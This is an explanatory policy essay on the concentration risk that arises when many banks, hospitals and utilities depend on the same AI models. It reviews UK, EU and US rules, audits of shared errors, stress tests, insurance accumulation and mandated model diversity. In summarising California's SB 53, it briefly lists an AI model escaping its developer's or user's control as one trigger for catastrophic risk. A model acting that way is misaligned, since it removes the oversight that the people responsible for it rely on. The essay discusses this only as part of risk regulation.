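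None of the first technology providers designated under the UK's critical third parties regime is mainly an AI developer. The Treasury expects the number of designations to remain small. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that the government may need to designate specific AI firms as the financial sector uses them more, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. Third-party AI is already in 53% of the most important AI systems at UK financial firms, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

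The Bank of England and two other regulators jointly oversee the designated suppliers, and the Bank's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) names "system-level risks" as a concern. The regulators can gather information and make and enforce rules, but only for services that matter to the whole financial sector. It is unclear whether these services include a language model hosted on a designated company's cloud. The regulators are consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of this oversight, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026).

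### Hospitals, electricity and public bodies

Outside finance, the main EU law is the NIS2 Directive, which sets cybersecurity duties for medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health, water and public administration. Each organisation must have backups and a plan for keeping its services running, consider the weaknesses of its direct suppliers, and warn the national authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident. If a hospital's records software depends on a language model, the model's provider supplies the software company rather than the hospital, so the hospital may leave it out of its assessment.

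NIS2 also allows EU governments, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency to jointly assess the supply chain of a critical technology. Under the directive's recitals, they should consider how heavily essential organisations rely on the technology and what alternatives exist, which comes close to assessing monoculture. They choose which technologies to assess, and they do not appear to have published an assessment of language models.

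The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers hazards such as floods and sabotage and leaves cybersecurity to NIS2. Governments must assess the risks to essential services at least every four years, including risks that arise because sectors depend on each other, and identify the most important operators. Those operators must then prepare their own plans, which can include alternative supply chains. Four years is a long interval for AI, given that ChatGPT launched only in late 2022.

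### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring, emergency patient triage and the safe operation of electricity and water supplies. Legislators postponed these duties in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk by their use and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

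Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and mentions backup plans as one way to make them robust. The company that sells the finished system has most of the duties, even if another company developed the model inside it. Deployers must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and stop using it if it seems dangerous.

None of these duties requires anyone to compare one system with another. A credit-scoring tool that wrongly rejects 2% of good applicants has the same accuracy whether one bank uses it or forty. Its seller must collect data on how it performs in use. That data could reveal an error that affects all the seller's customers, but not that a competitor's tool makes the same error because it uses the same model.

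The list of uses also exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so a payment filter that blocks honest customers at twenty banks would usually not be subject to these duties. Hacker and colleagues note that providers of high-risk systems must address false answers in their risk management, but that many ordinary chatbots are not high-risk.

| Rules | What covers one firm or system at a time | What covers the whole sector |
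|---|---|---|
| DORA | Registers, concentration assessments, exit plans | Oversight of critical suppliers, pooled incident reports |
| UK critical third parties | Firms' existing duties to manage their suppliers | Oversight of critical suppliers |
| NIS2 | Security measures, checks on direct suppliers | Optional joint assessments of a supply chain |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Operators' resilience plans | National risk assessments |
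| AI Act, high-risk duties | Accuracy, robustness, oversight, monitoring | Nothing comparable |

American state laws on advanced models are even narrower than the AI Act's rules on systemic risk. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of a few things the law lists: given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, originally set its threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but lawmakers rewrote it in 2026, largely modeling it on California's law. A model outage that led to 60 deaths at twenty hospitals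 would pass the harm threshold under either law, but it would not be a catastrophic risk because the model did none of the listed things.

### Testing many models or many firms at once

One proposal to fill these gaps is to audit a whole population of models and measure how often they fail together. Ross and colleagues point out that ordinary benchmarks miss these joint failures because they test models one at a time. The computing cost would be modest, because forty models answering 10,000 questions each would produce 400,000 answers, enough to compare all 780 pairs. Realistic test cases would cost more, because someone has to determine the right answer to each one.

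Good models rarely fail, so an audit needs many cases to measure how often they fail together. Suppose two models are each wrong 1% of the time and both are wrong on the same case 0.5% of the time. A test with 1,000 cases would find about five joint errors, but could easily find two or eight by chance. A test with 10,000 would find about 50, give or take seven.

Auditors would also have to choose whether to count agreement or joint errors. Agreement can be useful, as it was among the well-informed traders in Ross and colleagues' work, so penalizing it could make a market worse. Counting joint errors avoids this problem, but it doesn't settle the dispute over how many of them come from hard cases.

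A sector-wide stress test would check whether firms could cope if they all lost the same model on the same day. In 2024, the European Central Bank ran a joint exercise in which 109 banks had to show how they would recover from a cyberattack on their main databases. The UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests in January 2026.

A joint test can find problems that separate tests miss. Suppose twelve banks use provider A and all name provider B as their fallback. Each needs to send B 100 requests a second, and B has spare capacity for 500. Every bank would pass its own test, but B could serve only five of them if all twelve switched at once.

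Testing for lost access to a model on paper is cheap but may miss technical problems, while a live test could itself interrupt services. Fixing the problems a test finds could cost much more. British supervisors have encouraged the largest banks to examine recovery systems completely separate from their main ones, according to Khaleej Times, but these are expensive, and the authorities do not plan to make them compulsory. A test of lost access would also miss shared errors, because everyone in the test knows that the model has failed.

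### Changing the financial rules and the AI Act

Cecchetti and colleagues think existing financial rules can largely cope if adjusted. They suggest higher capital requirements to reflect AI-related operational risks, including extra capital for individual banks that use AI imprudently. They also suggest more frequent use of *circuit breakers*, which halt trading when a price moves too far, and faster central bank lending to more kinds of institution. These measures would help with losses and fire sales, but none would restore a model that became unavailable. Cecchetti and colleagues also say that concentrated providers and uniform models may require fundamental changes that go beyond the current rules for banks.

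The proposals have drawbacks. Prices can become more volatile as they approach a circuit breaker's threshold, and trading may move to countries without circuit breakers. Labels on financial products that use AI would inform customers, but labels that did not name the model would not reveal that firms depend on the same one.

Their boldest idea is to give AI providers a financial stake in the results of their models' use, much as investors expect hedge fund managers to put their own money into their funds. This would first require clear law on who is responsible when AI causes harm. It might backfire if only the largest providers could afford the stake, because firms would then have fewer suppliers to choose from.

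Supervisors would also need more staff and computing power. Cecchetti and colleagues recommend that supervisors pool resources across countries and, ideally, develop their own AI tools. If supervisors used the same commercial models as the banks, they could miss the same risks.

Hacker and colleagues propose reforms that would work through the AI Act. They want legislators to widen the definition of systemic risk and, until then, want guidelines or a new recital to make clear that an impact on the "Union market" need not be purely economic. They also want companies that build AI into large platforms to assess the AI and the platform together, since a search engine can spread one model's mistake to millions of people.

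Their own review of earlier research contains some of the best objections. Critics already find the Act's concept of systemic risk vague and worry that companies' assessments will only give an appearance of control. A wider definition could make both problems worse.

### What insurers do about accumulated losses

Insurers have a financial reason to care whether claims are correlated. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms against losing their AI model, and each has a 1% chance of a €1 million claim in a given year. If the claims are independent, the insurer expects to pay €10 million a year and would pay more than €20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the firms depend on one model and lose it together, the average annual cost is the same, but the insurer has to pay €1 billion about once a century.

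Insurers call this *accumulation* and usually limit what they pay for a single event or exclude it. Parametrix, a company that models such losses, estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost large American companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of it. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in liability policies.

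An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the firms with the risk. Insurers could instead ask customers which models they depend on and charge more to those that use a very common one. The higher price would give firms a reason to choose a less common model, which they otherwise lack because most of the benefit of doing so goes to others. This would work only if firms knew which models they depend on and competing insurers did not undercut the price. Cecchetti and colleagues add that supervisors should watch insurers that sell protection against AI risks, so that the risk does not build up in a few of them.

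### The case against forcing diversity

A regulator could go further and require firms in a sector to use different models. The main objection is that some firms would have to use worse ones. Suppose forty banks use a model that wrongly rejects 2% of good applicants, and a new rule makes twenty of them switch to one that wrongly rejects 4%. If each bank has 1,000 good applicants a month, total wrong rejections rise from 800 to 1,200 a month.

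In return, fewer people are rejected everywhere, but the size of the drop depends on how much the two models' errors overlap. With the shared model, every bank rejects the same 2% of good applicants. If the two models' errors are independent, the share rejected everywhere falls to 0.08%. If the weaker model repeats nine in ten of the better model's mistakes and adds others of its own, the share falls only to 1.8%, which is a small improvement for 400 extra wrong rejections a month.

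Several of the benchmark studies found that mistakes were more similar among more accurate models, even across companies, so a rule based only on the number of providers might add little independence. Using different models did help in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, but those models were all strong, and a mandatory rule would have to work even where good alternatives are scarce.

A firm that runs two models also has to pay for two sets of tests and contracts and share confidential data with two companies, which is easier for a large bank than for a small one. A strict rule on model diversity might push firms towards models that worry regulators for other reasons. According to Khaleej Times, American regulators are already asking banks whether they use AI from China.

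These objections are weaker for outages, because a second provider helps even if its model makes the same mistakes. For a few hours, a bank may be better off with a model that wrongly rejects 4% of applicants than with no model. A rule aimed at outages could also let banks choose their everyday models while requiring a tested standby for each critical service, which DORA's exit plans already partly do. The rule could have supervisors check that the chosen standbys have enough capacity to serve all the banks at once.
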